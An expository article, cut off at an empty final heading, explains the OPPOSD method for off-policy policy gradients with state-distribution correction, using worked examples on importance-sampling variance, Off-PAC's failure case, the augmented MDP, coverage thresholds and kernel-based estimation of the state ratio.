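# Emma Brunskill and co-authors on correcting the state distribution in off-policy policy gradients

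## Learning a new policy from logged data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program chooses an action, observes what follows, and adjusts its choices to collect more reward over time. It usually learns by trial and error, often over millions of trials in a simulator. Trial and error is a poor way to learn how to treat patients, and it is expensive in schools and shops. But hospitals, makers of educational software and online retailers have records of past decisions, such as which treatment a patient got and what happened next, which exercise a pupil saw, or which product a site recommended and whether anybody bought it. Off-policy methods use records of decisions made under one rule to evaluate or improve another.

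In *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction*, Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues (2019) proposed a method of this kind, called OPPOSD. A new decision rule picks different actions from the old one, and those actions lead to different situations later. Earlier methods that improved a rule by gradient steps generally corrected only for the difference in actions. OPPOSD also corrects for the difference in the situations that result.

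Yao Liu and Emma Brunskill of Stanford University wrote the paper with Adith Swaminathan and Alekh Agarwal. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv in April 2019, revised it in July, and presented a version at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. Brunskill, in *Publications*, lists it as an oral presentation at the 2019 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). Its title in the conference proceedings is *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with Stationary Distribution Correction* (2020), but it also circulates with "State" in place of "Stationary".

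### The decision problem

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as a patient's latest test results. An action is a choice open to the decision maker in that state, and a reward is a number that scores the immediate result. A policy assigns a probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ to each action $a$ in each state $s$. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of the states, actions and rewards, along with the probability of reaching each possible next state from a given state and action. The policy is not part of the MDP, so the same MDP can be run with many different policies. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

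The method assumes that nothing outside the recorded state influenced the choice of actions. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Liu, Raghu et al., 2018), an earlier paper by Yao Liu and Brunskill, states this requirement explicitly. It is a lot to assume with medical records, because a doctor may have acted on something that never entered the database.

A trajectory is one run of states, actions and rewards, and its return is the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.98$, a reward fifty steps away counts for about 36% of an immediate one. At $\gamma = 1$, all steps count equally, and if the process never ends, the average reward per step replaces the sum.

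Logged data are a fixed set of recorded states, actions, rewards and next states. The behavior policy $\mu$ is the rule that chose the actions in the data, and the target policy $\pi$ is the new rule to be evaluated or improved. Much of the literature uses "off-policy" for an easier setting, in which algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) and actor-critic with experience replay (ACER) reuse old data but also keep collecting new data with their current policy. If such an algorithm overrates an action, it will probably try the action and record a worse result than it estimated. OPPOSD learns from a fixed batch, so it cannot collect new data to correct such errors.

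### The policy gradient

Suppose a vector of parameters $\theta$, for instance the weights of a neural network, determines the policy. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to raise the expected return fastest. To write it down one needs the state distribution $d^\pi(s)$, which measures how often policy $\pi$ visits each state, with later steps discounted:

$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

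When $\gamma = 1$, $d^\pi(s)$ is the long-run share of time that the policy spends in $s$. The policy gradient theorem, which Richard Sutton and co-authors published in 2000, then gives

$$\nabla_\theta R^\pi = \sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s)\;Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Here $R^\pi$ is the expected return, scaled by $1-\gamma$ when $\gamma$ is below 1, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The gradient weights each state by how often the policy visits it, and in each state it shifts probability toward the actions with higher expected return. Surprisingly, the formula contains no derivative of $d^\pi$, even though changing $\theta$ also changes which states the policy reaches.

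Because $Q^\pi$ is not known in advance, an actor-critic method learns both a policy, called the actor, and an estimate of the return that follows from a state or action, called the critic. The actor uses this estimate in place of the true value. The alternative is to learn only the values and always take the action that looks best. Degris, White and Sutton (2012) give reasons against this in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic*: the resulting policy is deterministic even where the best one is random, finding the best action is hard when there are many, and a small change in the estimated values can change the policy abruptly.

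A learner that can run its own policy can easily estimate the sums in the theorem, because the states and actions it meets come from $d^\pi$ and $\pi$. In logged data both come from $\mu$. Yao Liu and colleagues illustrated the two mismatches in a 2018 paper with the example of a clinician who amputates a limb. The records do not show how the patient would have fared without the operation, which is the mismatch in actions. The long series of health states recorded after the amputation would also probably have looked quite different had the clinician left the limb alone, which is the mismatch in states. Most work on causal inference deals with a single decision, where only the mismatch in actions arises.

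### Importance sampling and the variance of trajectory weights

Importance sampling is the standard way to estimate an average under one distribution using samples from another. It weights each sample by its probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. For a single decision, this weight is the action ratio $\rho(s,a) = \pi(a\mid s)/\mu(a\mid s)$. If doctors gave drug A to 20% of patients and drug B to the rest, and a new policy would give A to 80%, records with drug A get a weight of 4 and records with drug B a weight of 0.25. The method works only if $\mu$ has some chance of taking every action that $\pi$ might take.

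The same idea extends to whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and what remains is the trajectory weight

$$\rho_{0:t} = \prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\mu(a_k\mid s_k)}.$$

The weight corrects for both the actions and the states they lead to. It can be computed without knowing how the environment works, and the weighted average has the correct expected value.

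Trajectory weights can have very high variance. If the two drug policies make ten decisions in a row, with the same probabilities each time, the weight still averages 1, but its variance is about 131,000. The most common kind of record, with drug A on two of the ten occasions, gets a weight of roughly 0.0002. A record with drug A every time gets a weight above one million, but occurs only about once in ten million patients. Reducing the standard error of the average weight to 0.1 would require about 13 million patients.

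Qiang Liu, Tang and colleagues named this growth in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018), where the horizon is the number of steps. Qiang Liu is not a co-author of the OPPOSD paper. A refinement called per-decision importance sampling helps somewhat. It still multiplies action ratios together, but it weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions cannot affect earlier rewards.

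They also give an example in which the exponential variance is avoidable. The states form a circle, and the behavior policy mostly steps clockwise while the target policy mostly steps counterclockwise, with the probabilities exactly reversed. Trajectory weights have exponentially large variance, but by symmetry both policies spend the same share of time in every state, so one action ratio per step is enough to estimate the average reward. In general the two shares differ, and one also needs the state ratio $w(s) = d^\pi(s)/d^\mu(s)$, which must be estimated from the data.

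The argument for state-based weights applies to long horizons. A few months after the OPPOSD paper, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) proved in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that, under mild assumptions, the variance of plain trajectory weighting always grows exponentially with the horizon. Weights based on how often each policy reaches a state and action can, under certain conditions, reduce this to growth with the square of the horizon. For short horizons, they found that the variances of the methods have no fixed order. In one two-step problem, the variance was 0.23 with the full trajectory weight, 0.27 with per-decision weights and 0.32 with state-based weights, even though they assumed the state-based ratios were known exactly. This can happen because the variance of a sum depends on how its terms vary together, and replacing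 each weight with a less variable one can make the terms reinforce each other.

### Brunskill's work on logged data up to 2019

In the research statement *Emma Brunskill*, Brunskill says her goal is to build AI systems that "learn from few samples to robustly make good decisions". She contrasts this with most reinforcement learning, which assumes a good simulator and trials that are easy to run. Her examples of tasks with neither are treating advanced liver cancer and training computer technicians. Importance sampling can still work in such settings. She used it on data from 11,000 learners playing Refraction, a game that teaches fractions, to find a policy with an estimated 30% gain in engagement, and a later trial with 2,000 learners confirmed the gain.

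Most of her papers on logged data before OPPOSD concern off-policy evaluation, which means estimating a target policy's return without running the policy. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) introduces two estimators based on the doubly robust estimator, which uses trajectory weights to correct errors in the predictions of an approximate MDP model. The first divides each weight by the sum of the weights at that step, which introduces some bias but usually removes a good deal of variance. With a single trajectory, the normalized weight is always 1, so the result is an estimate of the behavior policy's return; it moves toward the target policy's return as trajectories accumulate. The second estimator, MAGIC, blends the first with a purely model-based estimate to minimize the mean squared error. In their simulations, its error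 was often orders of magnitude lower than that of existing methods.

The 2018 paper on representation balancing addresses the problem through the model. A model that fits the logged data well may still be wrong about the states that the target policy would reach. Liu and colleagues derived an upper bound on that error and trained the model to minimize the bound. The bound includes the model's prediction error and the distance, in the model's internal representation, between states reached after actions that match the target policy and states reached after actions that depart from it. The resulting estimates had lower error than earlier ones on a standard benchmark and on a simulator of HIV treatment.

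All of these methods evaluate an existing policy, while OPPOSD searches for a better one.

In March 2019, a month before the OPPOSD preprint, Brunskill (2019) said in the talk *Better Reinforcement Learning for Human in the Loop Systems* that her group aimed to develop transparent and accountable methods for fields such as education and healthcare. That November, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues including Brunskill, proposed a framework for algorithms whose users can specify behavior to avoid. According to Brunskill, their algorithm found personal insulin doses that met limits on low blood sugar, using three to five months of patient data in a simulator. Stanford News (2019) reported that the group was not ready to try it on real people. OPPOSD is also meant to spare people risky trials by using old data, but it maximizes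 expected return and has no such safety constraint.

### Off-PAC: one action ratio per step

For policy gradients, the main way around the exponential variance was the off-policy actor-critic method of 2012, Off-PAC. Degris and colleagues began by changing the goal. In place of the return that the target policy would earn on its own, they maximized its value averaged over the states that the behavior policy visits:

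$$J(\theta) = \sum_s d^\mu(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Differentiating the product $\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$ gives two terms. One contains the change in the action probabilities. The other contains the change in $Q^\pi$ itself, which depends on $\theta$ because the policy goes on acting after the current step. The second term is hard to estimate from off-policy data, so they dropped it. What is left is an average that logged data can supply directly:

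$$g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu,\;a\sim\mu}\big[\rho(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

In its simplest form, the algorithm processes one recorded step at a time. It computes the action ratio $\rho$ and the error of the critic's prediction, $\delta = r + \gamma\hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$, where $\hat V$ is the critic's estimate of the return from a state and $s'$ is the next state. It uses $\delta$ to adjust the critic, then moves the actor's parameters in proportion to $\rho\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s)$. An action that did better than the critic predicted becomes more likely. The algorithm doesn't multiply ratios over time, so in the drug example no weight exceeds 4, however many decisions there are. Degris and colleagues found that Off-PAC outperformed three value-based algorithms on three benchmark problems, and later methods, including ACER, built on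 it.

The dropped term captures how a change in the policy affects everything that happens afterwards. The proof of the policy gradient theorem expands this term step by step to get an average over the states that $\pi$ itself visits. Without the term, the average stays over the behavior policy's states. The states where $\pi$ would spend most of its time then count for little in the update if the behavior policy seldom visited them.

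Degris and colleagues first argued that the shortcut was sound for policies in general. After Hamid Reza Maei pointed out a problem, they added an erratum restricting their theory to tabular policies, which have separate parameters for every state. The weighting of states hardly matters for these policies, because improving the choice in one state does not affect the choice in another. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so an update has to trade one state off against another, and $d^\mu$ determines how much each state counts. They acknowledged in the erratum that when the two state distributions differ a lot, it is unclear whether an update that helps under the behavior policy's weighting also helps under the target policy's. The OPPOSD paper resolves this doubt with a small problem in which Off-PAC's gradient is zero for every policy in the class, including the worst.

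## Correcting the gradient for the states a policy visits

### An example where Off-PAC's gradient is zero

The problem starts in a state $s_0$, where going left leads to $s_1$ and going right leads to $s_2$. In $s_1$, left is worth 1 and right is worth 1/2. In $s_2$, left is worth 0 and right is worth 1/2. The behavior policy goes left or right with equal probability everywhere, so the logged data cover every state and action well. The target policies always go left in $s_0$. A single parameter $\alpha$ sets their probability of going left in both $s_1$ and $s_2$, as happens when a policy represents two states identically.

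Since the target policy never reaches $s_2$, its return is $\alpha\cdot 1+(1-\alpha)\cdot\tfrac12=(1+\alpha)/2$, which rises from 1/2 for the worst policy ($\alpha=0$) to 1 for the best ($\alpha=1$).

Liu and colleagues gave Off-PAC a perfect critic and worked out its gradient. Raising $\alpha$ moves probability from right to left, so each state contributes the value of left minus the value of right, weighted by how often the behavior policy visits that state:

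$$g(\alpha)=\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12\left(0-\tfrac12\right)=0.$$

A loss in $s_2$, which the target policy never visits, cancels the gain in $s_1$. This happens at every value of $\alpha$, so Off-PAC stays at the worst policy if it starts there, however much data it has.

The true gradient is the slope of the return, $(1+\alpha)/2$, which is 1/2 everywhere. The paper gives it as $(1+\alpha)/4$, which can't be right because a return that is linear in $\alpha$ has a constant slope. The printed expression is half the return, so it looks like the return was rescaled but not differentiated. The paper also names $s_3$ and $s_4$ as the states the policy can't distinguish, although $\alpha$ ties together $s_1$ and $s_2$. Neither error affects the conclusion that the true gradient is positive for every $\alpha$ and leads to the best policy, while Off-PAC's gradient is zero.

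This does not contradict Off-PAC's convergence guarantee, because the policy here is not tabular. With separate parameters for $s_1$ and $s_2$, the same calculation gives a gradient of $+1/4$ for going left in $s_1$ and $-1/4$ for going left in $s_2$, and both updates improve the policy.

Off-PAC's objective is also highest at $\alpha=1$ here. The values of $s_1$ and $s_2$ add up to 1 for any $\alpha$, but the objective also includes the value of $s_0$, which rises with $\alpha$. Off-PAC's gradient leaves out this increase because it comes through $Q^\pi(s_0,\text{left})$, in the term that the algorithm drops.

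### The corrected gradient

OPPOSD starts from the policy gradient theorem, which averages over the target policy's own states and actions. Suppose for now that the behavior policy has some chance of reaching every state and action that the target policy reaches. Then one can multiply and divide by $d^\mu(s)$ in the theorem's sum over states, and by $\mu(a\mid s)$ in its sum over actions:

$$\nabla_\theta R^\pi=\sum_s d^\mu(s)\,\frac{d^\pi(s)}{d^\mu(s)}\sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

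The two fractions are the state ratio $w(s)$ and the action ratio $\rho(s,a)$. What remains outside them, $d^\mu(s)\,\mu(a\mid s)$, is the frequency of each state and action in the logged data. The double sum is therefore an average over the data:

$$\nabla_\theta R^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu,\;a\sim\mu}\big[w(s)\,\rho(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

This is equation (2) of the paper. Off-PAC's formula is the same with $w(s)$ set to 1. In the example, the target policy reaches $s_1$ twice as often as the behavior policy and never reaches $s_2$, so $w(s_1)=2$ and $w(s_2)=0$. The gradient becomes $\tfrac12\cdot2\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot0\cdot(-\tfrac12)=\tfrac12$, which is the true slope.

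Like Off-PAC's weights, these weights avoid the exponential growth of trajectory weights, but they can still be large for states that are common under the target policy and rare in the data. The formula is exact only if $w$ and $Q^\pi$ are exact, and in practice the algorithm has to estimate both.

### Changing the objective instead

In 2018 Ehsan Imani and co-authors restored Off-PAC's missing term with ACE, which weights each update by a running total of earlier action ratios. But like Off-PAC, ACE still maximizes value averaged over the behavior policy's states, and Zhang, Boehmer and Whiteson showed in *Generalized Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2019) that this objective can itself select the wrong policy.

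Their example has two circular routes that meet in a state A. From A, a policy enters the outer circle through B or the inner one through C, and the behavior policy picks each half the time. With a discount factor of 0.6, B has a value of about 3.6 and C about 5, and these values barely depend on the target policy. The average value over the states the behavior policy visits is highest when the target policy goes from A to C. But a policy that runs forever gets more reward per step on the outer circle, which contains the most valuable state. The policy is tabular, so this mismatch does not come from treating different states as the same.

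Zhang and colleagues considered it infeasible to optimize directly for the target policy's own long-run states in a process that never ends. As a compromise, they proposed an objective that averages value over the states of a hypothetical process. At each step, this process follows the target policy with an adjustable probability $\hat\gamma$ and otherwise jumps to a state drawn from the behavior policy's distribution. At $\hat\gamma=0$ the objective is the same as ACE's, and at $\hat\gamma=1$ it uses the target policy's own states. A value of 0.6 was enough to change the solution in the two-circle problem. In simulated robot tasks, 0.2 was enough for their algorithm, Geoff-PAC, to outperform both Off-PAC and ACE.

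Geoff-PAC also learns a ratio of state distributions, but its gradient needs a second term for how that ratio changes with the policy. Equation (2) has no such term because OPPOSD keeps the ordinary expected return as its objective. OPPOSD would not always pick the outer circle. If the process starts in A and $\gamma=0.6$, the inner circle has the higher discounted return, and a correct gradient leads to it. The outer circle has the higher discounted return only when $\gamma$ is large enough.

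### When the wrong state distribution does little harm

Many successful algorithms use the wrong state distribution even when they collect their own data. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and similar algorithms usually run the current policy, store the steps and sample from them uniformly, without discounting later steps as the policy gradient theorem requires.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, studied the effect of omitting the correction. For tabular policies, they proved that the uncorrected updates still reach the best possible return if the process can start in any state. The error can even shrink faster than with the correct gradient. Which update is faster in the long run depends on the optimal policy's discounted share of visits to each state divided by its undiscounted share, averaged over the states.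 If this average is below 1, the uncorrected update is faster. With two states, discounted shares of 90% and 10% and undiscounted shares of 80% and 20% give 0.81, so the uncorrected update ends up with about 19% less error after the same number of steps. Swapping the two pairs of shares gives 1.44, so the uncorrected update is slower. The comparison assumes equal step sizes, a softmax policy and a single best action in each state.

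For other policies, including neural networks, the guarantee is weaker. Wang and colleagues bounded the gap between the two state distributions by a constant times $1-\gamma$, so the gap shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Under further smoothness assumptions, the uncorrected updates come close to a point where the true gradient is zero. In Wang and colleagues' neural network experiments, the uncorrected version often learned faster at low discount factors.

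These results are for on-policy methods, where both distributions describe visits by the same policy and differ only in how they weight later steps. The gap between the state distributions of a behavior policy and a target policy doesn't shrink as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and it is present in the example at the start of this section, which has no discounting.

### The augmented MDP

The derivation of equation (2) divides by $d^\mu(s)$, so it fails for any state that the behavior policy never visits, where $d^\mu(s)$ is zero. Few datasets come close to covering everything that any policy might do, so Liu and colleagues assume only that the data cover at least one optimal policy. But gradient ascent passes through many other policies on the way, and the data may not cover some of them.

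They solve this by computing the gradient in a modified copy of the decision problem, called the augmented MDP. It contains the states that the behavior policy visits, plus one new state $s_{abs}$ that yields zero reward and has no exit. If the behavior policy never takes an action in some state, that action yields zero reward in the copy and leads to $s_{abs}$. Actions that the behavior policy does take keep their rewards and transitions, except that any transition to an unvisited state leads to $s_{abs}$ instead.

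Theorem 1 of the paper states that no policy has a higher return in the copy than in the original, and that an optimal policy covered by the data has the same return in both. This holds because the rewards along a trajectory are identical in both until the first state and action outside the data. After that, they are zero in the copy and at least zero in the original. A covered optimal policy never reaches that point, so its return is the same in both. It also remains optimal in the copy, since every other policy's return is no higher there than in the original.

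The copy also fixes the derivation. Any action outside the data has $Q^\pi(s,a)=0$ in the copy, so leaving it out doesn't change the sum. Because the behavior policy never leaves the data, the logged records are also valid records of the copy. Equation (2) therefore gives the exact gradient of the copy's return, even for a policy that would often leave the data. To estimate the state ratio, the algorithm also supplements the data with some artificial transitions to $s_{abs}$.

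The proof needs rewards that are never negative, and the paper assumes that they lie between 0 and 1. If every step instead had a reward of $-1$, with $\gamma=0.98$, a policy that stayed within the data forever would have a discounted sum of $-50$, and one that left immediately would score 0. The copy would then favor leaving the data, which it should discourage. If the rewards have a known lower limit and the process never ends, adding a constant to every reward solves this without changing which policy is best.

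With $\gamma=1$, the copy is useless for most policies. A policy that earns 1 at every step but has a 0.1% chance per step of leaving the data eventually enters $s_{abs}$, so its long-run average reward is zero, the same as for a policy that leaves at once. With $\gamma=0.98$, it would keep about 95% of its value. For average-reward problems, Liu and colleagues therefore recommend either assuming that the behavior policy covers everything or using a discount factor below 1.

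A more practical weakness is that the copy treats a state and action as covered if the behavior policy has any chance of producing them. If one patient in a million received an unusual drug and recovered, that treatment counts as covered, even though its estimated value depends on a single outcome. An algorithm that searches for the highest estimated value over many such rare cases will tend to pick those that turned out well by luck.

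### A threshold on coverage

A year later, the same four authors addressed this in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), which counts a state-action pair as covered only if it is common enough in the data. They estimate the pair's frequency, $\hat d^\mu(s,a)$, and choose a threshold $b$. The filter $\zeta(s,a)$ equals 1 if $\hat d^\mu(s,a)\ge b$ and 0 otherwise.

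They apply the filter to methods that learn values, so these algorithms don't use the policy gradient or the state ratio. Such methods rely on the Bellman backup, which updates the estimated value of an action to the reward plus the discounted estimated value of what comes next. If $f$ is the current estimate, the filtered version is

$$(\tilde{\mathcal T}^{\pi}f)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\zeta(s',a')\,f(s',a')\Big].$$

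A next step with too little data is given a value of zero, the lowest possible when returns cannot be negative. The lucky drug from the example would therefore add nothing to the value of any treatment that led up to it.

MBS-PI (Marginalized Behavior Supported Policy Iteration) alternates between two steps. It first estimates the current policy's value by repeating the filtered backup, fitting a value function to the data each time. Then it switches to the policy with the highest filtered value. MBS-QI (Q iteration) combines the steps by using the best filtered action in each backup.

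Some earlier algorithms also filtered actions, but only by how likely each action was in a given state. In a state with a single record, the recorded action has an estimated probability of 100%, so it passes. Another algorithm, SPIBB, fell back on the behavior policy where data were scarce. That works if the behavior policy is known, but an estimate of it from a few records can be badly wrong. On two small test problems, Liu and colleagues found that such methods got worse as the dataset grew and rare events began to appear, and recovered only when the dataset became very large. MBS-PI and MBS-QI found the optimal policy in both problems. Their threshold was ten divided by the number of records, so a state-action pair had to appear at least ten times.

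Older guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset usually assumed a limit on how much more often *any* policy could visit a state and action than the data did. Suppose there are two actions, and the data contain the good one 99.9% of the time. Learning to choose it should be easy, yet a policy that always chose the bad action would exceed its frequency in the data by a factor of 1,000, and the older error bounds would grow accordingly. The 2020 guarantee compares the learned policy only with policies that rarely enter filtered-out territory. If one of these is optimal, and if the value functions and policies available to MBS-PI are rich enough, then with high probability

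$$v^{\hat\pi}\ \ge\ v^{*}-\mathcal{O}\!\left(C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+C\epsilon_\mu+\epsilon\right)\frac{V_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3},\qquad C=\frac{U}{b}.$$

Here $v^{\hat\pi}$ and $v^*$ are the returns of the learned and optimal policies, $n$ is the number of records, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\Pi|$ count the candidate value functions and policies, and $\delta$ sets the probability of failure. $\epsilon_\mu$ is the error in the estimated frequencies, and $\epsilon$ is the optimal policy's chance of entering pairs with a frequency of $2b$ or less. $U$ limits how concentrated any policy's visits can be at a given step, and is at most 1 with discrete states and actions. In the two-action example, $b=0.5$ gives $C=2$ instead of 1,000.

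If the data don't cover an optimal policy, MBS-PI still comes close to the best policy they do cover. The guarantee for MBS-QI has an extra error term, which can be large when the best covered policy is far from optimal. The proof for MBS-PI reuses the zero-reward state from 2019. The bound is more useful for showing how the error depends on coverage and data than for predicting its size, because the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ alone is 125,000 at $\gamma=0.98$.

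Liu and colleagues tested MBS-QI on CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, with the states sorted into 10,000 bins. They collected 10,000 transitions from a nearly optimal policy that took random actions between 10% and 90% of the time. MBS-QI was the only method that did better than both imitating the data and ordinary value iteration at every noise level. The thresholds they tried, 0.005, 0.001 and 0.0001, correspond to 50, 10 and 1 occurrences in the data. However, they reported results using the best threshold for each method, which a hospital could not find by trying several policies on patients.

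Another test involved controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using 100,000 transitions from a noisy, nearly optimal policy. They added a state filter to BCQ, an existing algorithm that already avoided unlikely actions. The filter ignored future value from the least typical 2% of states, as measured by a neural network trained on the data. BCQ alone reached a good policy but lost it as training continued, which did not happen with the filter. This is good evidence for filtering on states as well as actions, since the filter was the only difference, but it comes from five runs on one robot.

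They suggested choosing $b$ without trial runs by starting from the number of records needed for a reliable estimate, then checking how often the learned policy's actions pass the filter in the recorded states and lowering $b$ if too few do. They also considered applying the threshold to the ratio between the target policy's visits and the data. That would remove the need for $U$, but every new policy would need its own filter. They warned against relying on these methods in practice without further work, because no such algorithm combined low variability between runs, reliable stopping at a good policy and a sharp confidence interval for that policy's performance.

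### Later work on confidence intervals

Brunskill has since worked on the last of these problems. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025), which she co-authored, constructs confidence intervals for a new policy's return from a mixture of real and synthetic trajectories. Synthetic data can fill gaps in the records, but a model that generates unrealistic patients will also give misleading returns.

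Their method DR-PPI fits a generative model to half of the real data and simulates the target policy in it. It then uses the other half to correct the average simulated return. For each real trajectory, it multiplies the observed return by an importance weight and subtracts the average simulated return from the same starting state. The mean of these differences estimates the model's bias. DR-PPI then repeats the procedure with the halves swapped and averages the two results. As the amount of real and simulated data grows, the resulting confidence interval contains the policy's true value with at least the stated probability. A companion method, CP-Gen, gives intervals for a particular starting state, such as a stage of a disease.

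Mandyam and colleagues tested the methods on simulations of inventory management, robot control and sepsis treatment, and on MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. The intervals consistently covered the true values and were at least as narrow as those from methods using only real data. But both methods correct for the change of policy with products of action ratios over whole trajectories, or close variants of them, so they have the variance problem that OPPOSD was designed to avoid. To keep the intervals from becoming extremely wide, the researchers sometimes cap the largest weights at a level that grows with the square root of the number of samples. The cap introduces some bias, which their guarantees don't account for.

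Judging by their titles, three other 2025 papers on Brunskill's publication list are related work in education. They cover reinforcement learning for a tutor based on a language model, choosing feedback for teachers and students from existing data, and predicting students' long-term results from software logs. The papers she lists under 2026 are about exams written by AI, support for changing habits, and simulated practice for counselors.

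## Estimating the state ratio from data

If the behavior policy is known, the action ratio can be calculated directly. The state ratio is harder to estimate because it depends on how often the untried target policy would visit each state. The usual methods for estimating a ratio of two distributions need samples from both, and logged data contain none from the target policy. OPPOSD therefore uses the estimator that Qiang Liu and colleagues published in 2018, which relies on how visits to different states depend on one another.

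### The balance condition

Every visit to a state either starts a trajectory or follows a step from some earlier state. With discounting, this gives

$$d^\pi(s')=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ the transition probability. Now replace $d^\pi(s)$ with $w(s)\,d^\mu(s)$ and $\pi$ with $\rho\,\mu$. The sum becomes an average over transitions made by the behavior policy, and the logged data are a sample of those.

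One could test a candidate $w$ by checking this equation in each state. But when states are continuous, the data rarely contain two transitions into exactly the same state, so there is nothing to average. Qiang Liu and colleagues instead multiply by a test function $f$, which gives each state a number, and average over all states:

$$L(w,f)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim d^\mu}\big[\big(w(s)\rho(s,a)-w(s')\big)f(s')\big]+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_0}\big[(1-w(s))f(s)\big].$$

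In the first term, $w(s)\rho(s,a)$ is how many times as often the target policy makes a transition as the behavior policy does, and $w(s')$ is the same ratio for visits to the state where the transition ends. The second term accounts for starting states, which are equally frequent under both policies. They proved that if $\gamma<1$ and the behavior policy visits every state, $w$ is the true state ratio if and only if $L(w,f)=0$ for every $f$.

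In an example with two states, A and B, going left leads to A and going right leads to B, from either state. Half of all trajectories start in each state, and $\gamma=0.9$. The behavior policy goes left or right with equal probability, so it spends half its time in each state. The target policy goes right with probability 0.9, so it is in B with probability 0.5 at the start and 0.9 at every later step. This gives $d^\pi(B)=0.1\cdot0.5+0.9\cdot0.9=0.86$. The true ratios are $w(B)=0.86/0.5=1.72$ and $w(A)=0.14/0.5=0.28$.

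To check the condition, let $f$ be 1 on B and 0 on A. Only steps to the right count in the first term. They make up half the data, their action ratio is $0.9/0.5=1.8$, and the average of $w$ over the states they come from is 1. The two terms are

$$0.9\cdot0.5\,(1\cdot1.8-1.72)=0.036,\qquad 0.1\cdot0.5\,(1-1.72)=-0.036,$$

and they cancel. Setting $w=1$ everywhere, as Off-PAC does, gives $L=0.36$ instead. More generally, for any candidate that averages 1 over the data, $L=0.86-0.5\,w(B)$. This is the target policy's true share of visits to B minus the share that the candidate implies.

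### Why only the true ratio passes

The proof rewrites $L$ in terms of the candidate's error. If $w^*$ is the true ratio, then

$$L(w,f)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu}\Big[\big(w^*(s)-w(s)\big)\big(f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(s')\mid s]\big)\Big].$$

The true ratio makes this zero for any $f$. A wrong candidate could also make it zero for some $f$, because errors in different states can cancel. To detect an error in a particular state, let $f(s)$ be the expected discounted number of visits to that state when the target policy starts from $s$. The second bracket is then 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, so $L$ equals only that state's error times its $d^\mu$.

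If the goal is only to estimate a policy's return, one test function is enough. Qiang Liu and colleagues showed that when $f$ is the target policy's value function, $L(w,f)$ equals the error that $w$ causes in the estimated return. The same algebra works for a policy gradient if $f$ is instead the value function of an imaginary problem whose reward in each state is that state's contribution to the gradient.

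### Using a kernel to search over test functions

No algorithm can try every function, so the 2018 method restricts $f$ to functions built from a kernel $k(s,\bar s)$, a measure of how similar two states are. These functions form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, in which each function has a length, and the method considers those of length at most 1. Since $L$ is linear in $f$, finding the worst test function is like finding the direction in which a slope is steepest, and the answer has a formula. With $\gamma=1$ and $\Delta=w(s)\rho(s,a)-w(s')$, it is

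$$\max_f L(w,f)^2=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\,\bar\Delta\,k(s',\bar s')\big],$$

where the average runs over two independently drawn transitions and the bars mark the second one. When $\gamma<1$, the starting states add similar terms. Two transitions that end in similar states raise the loss if their imbalances have the same sign and lower it if the signs differ. The kernel thus lets nearby states stand in for the repeated visits that continuous data lack.

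The search over both $w$ and $f$ is now a minimization over $w$ alone. In the two-state example, suppose the kernel is 1 for identical states and 0 otherwise. For candidates $w$ that average 1, the loss is $2(0.86-0.5\,w(B))^2$, which is smallest at $w(B)=1.72$.

In OPPOSD, $w$ is a neural network with positive outputs, and similarity decreases smoothly with the distance between states. Yao Liu and colleagues draw two separate batches of transitions for each estimate of the loss, because squaring the average of a single batch would add that batch's sampling noise to the result. They update $w$ several times before each policy update.

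### How much variance the state ratio saves

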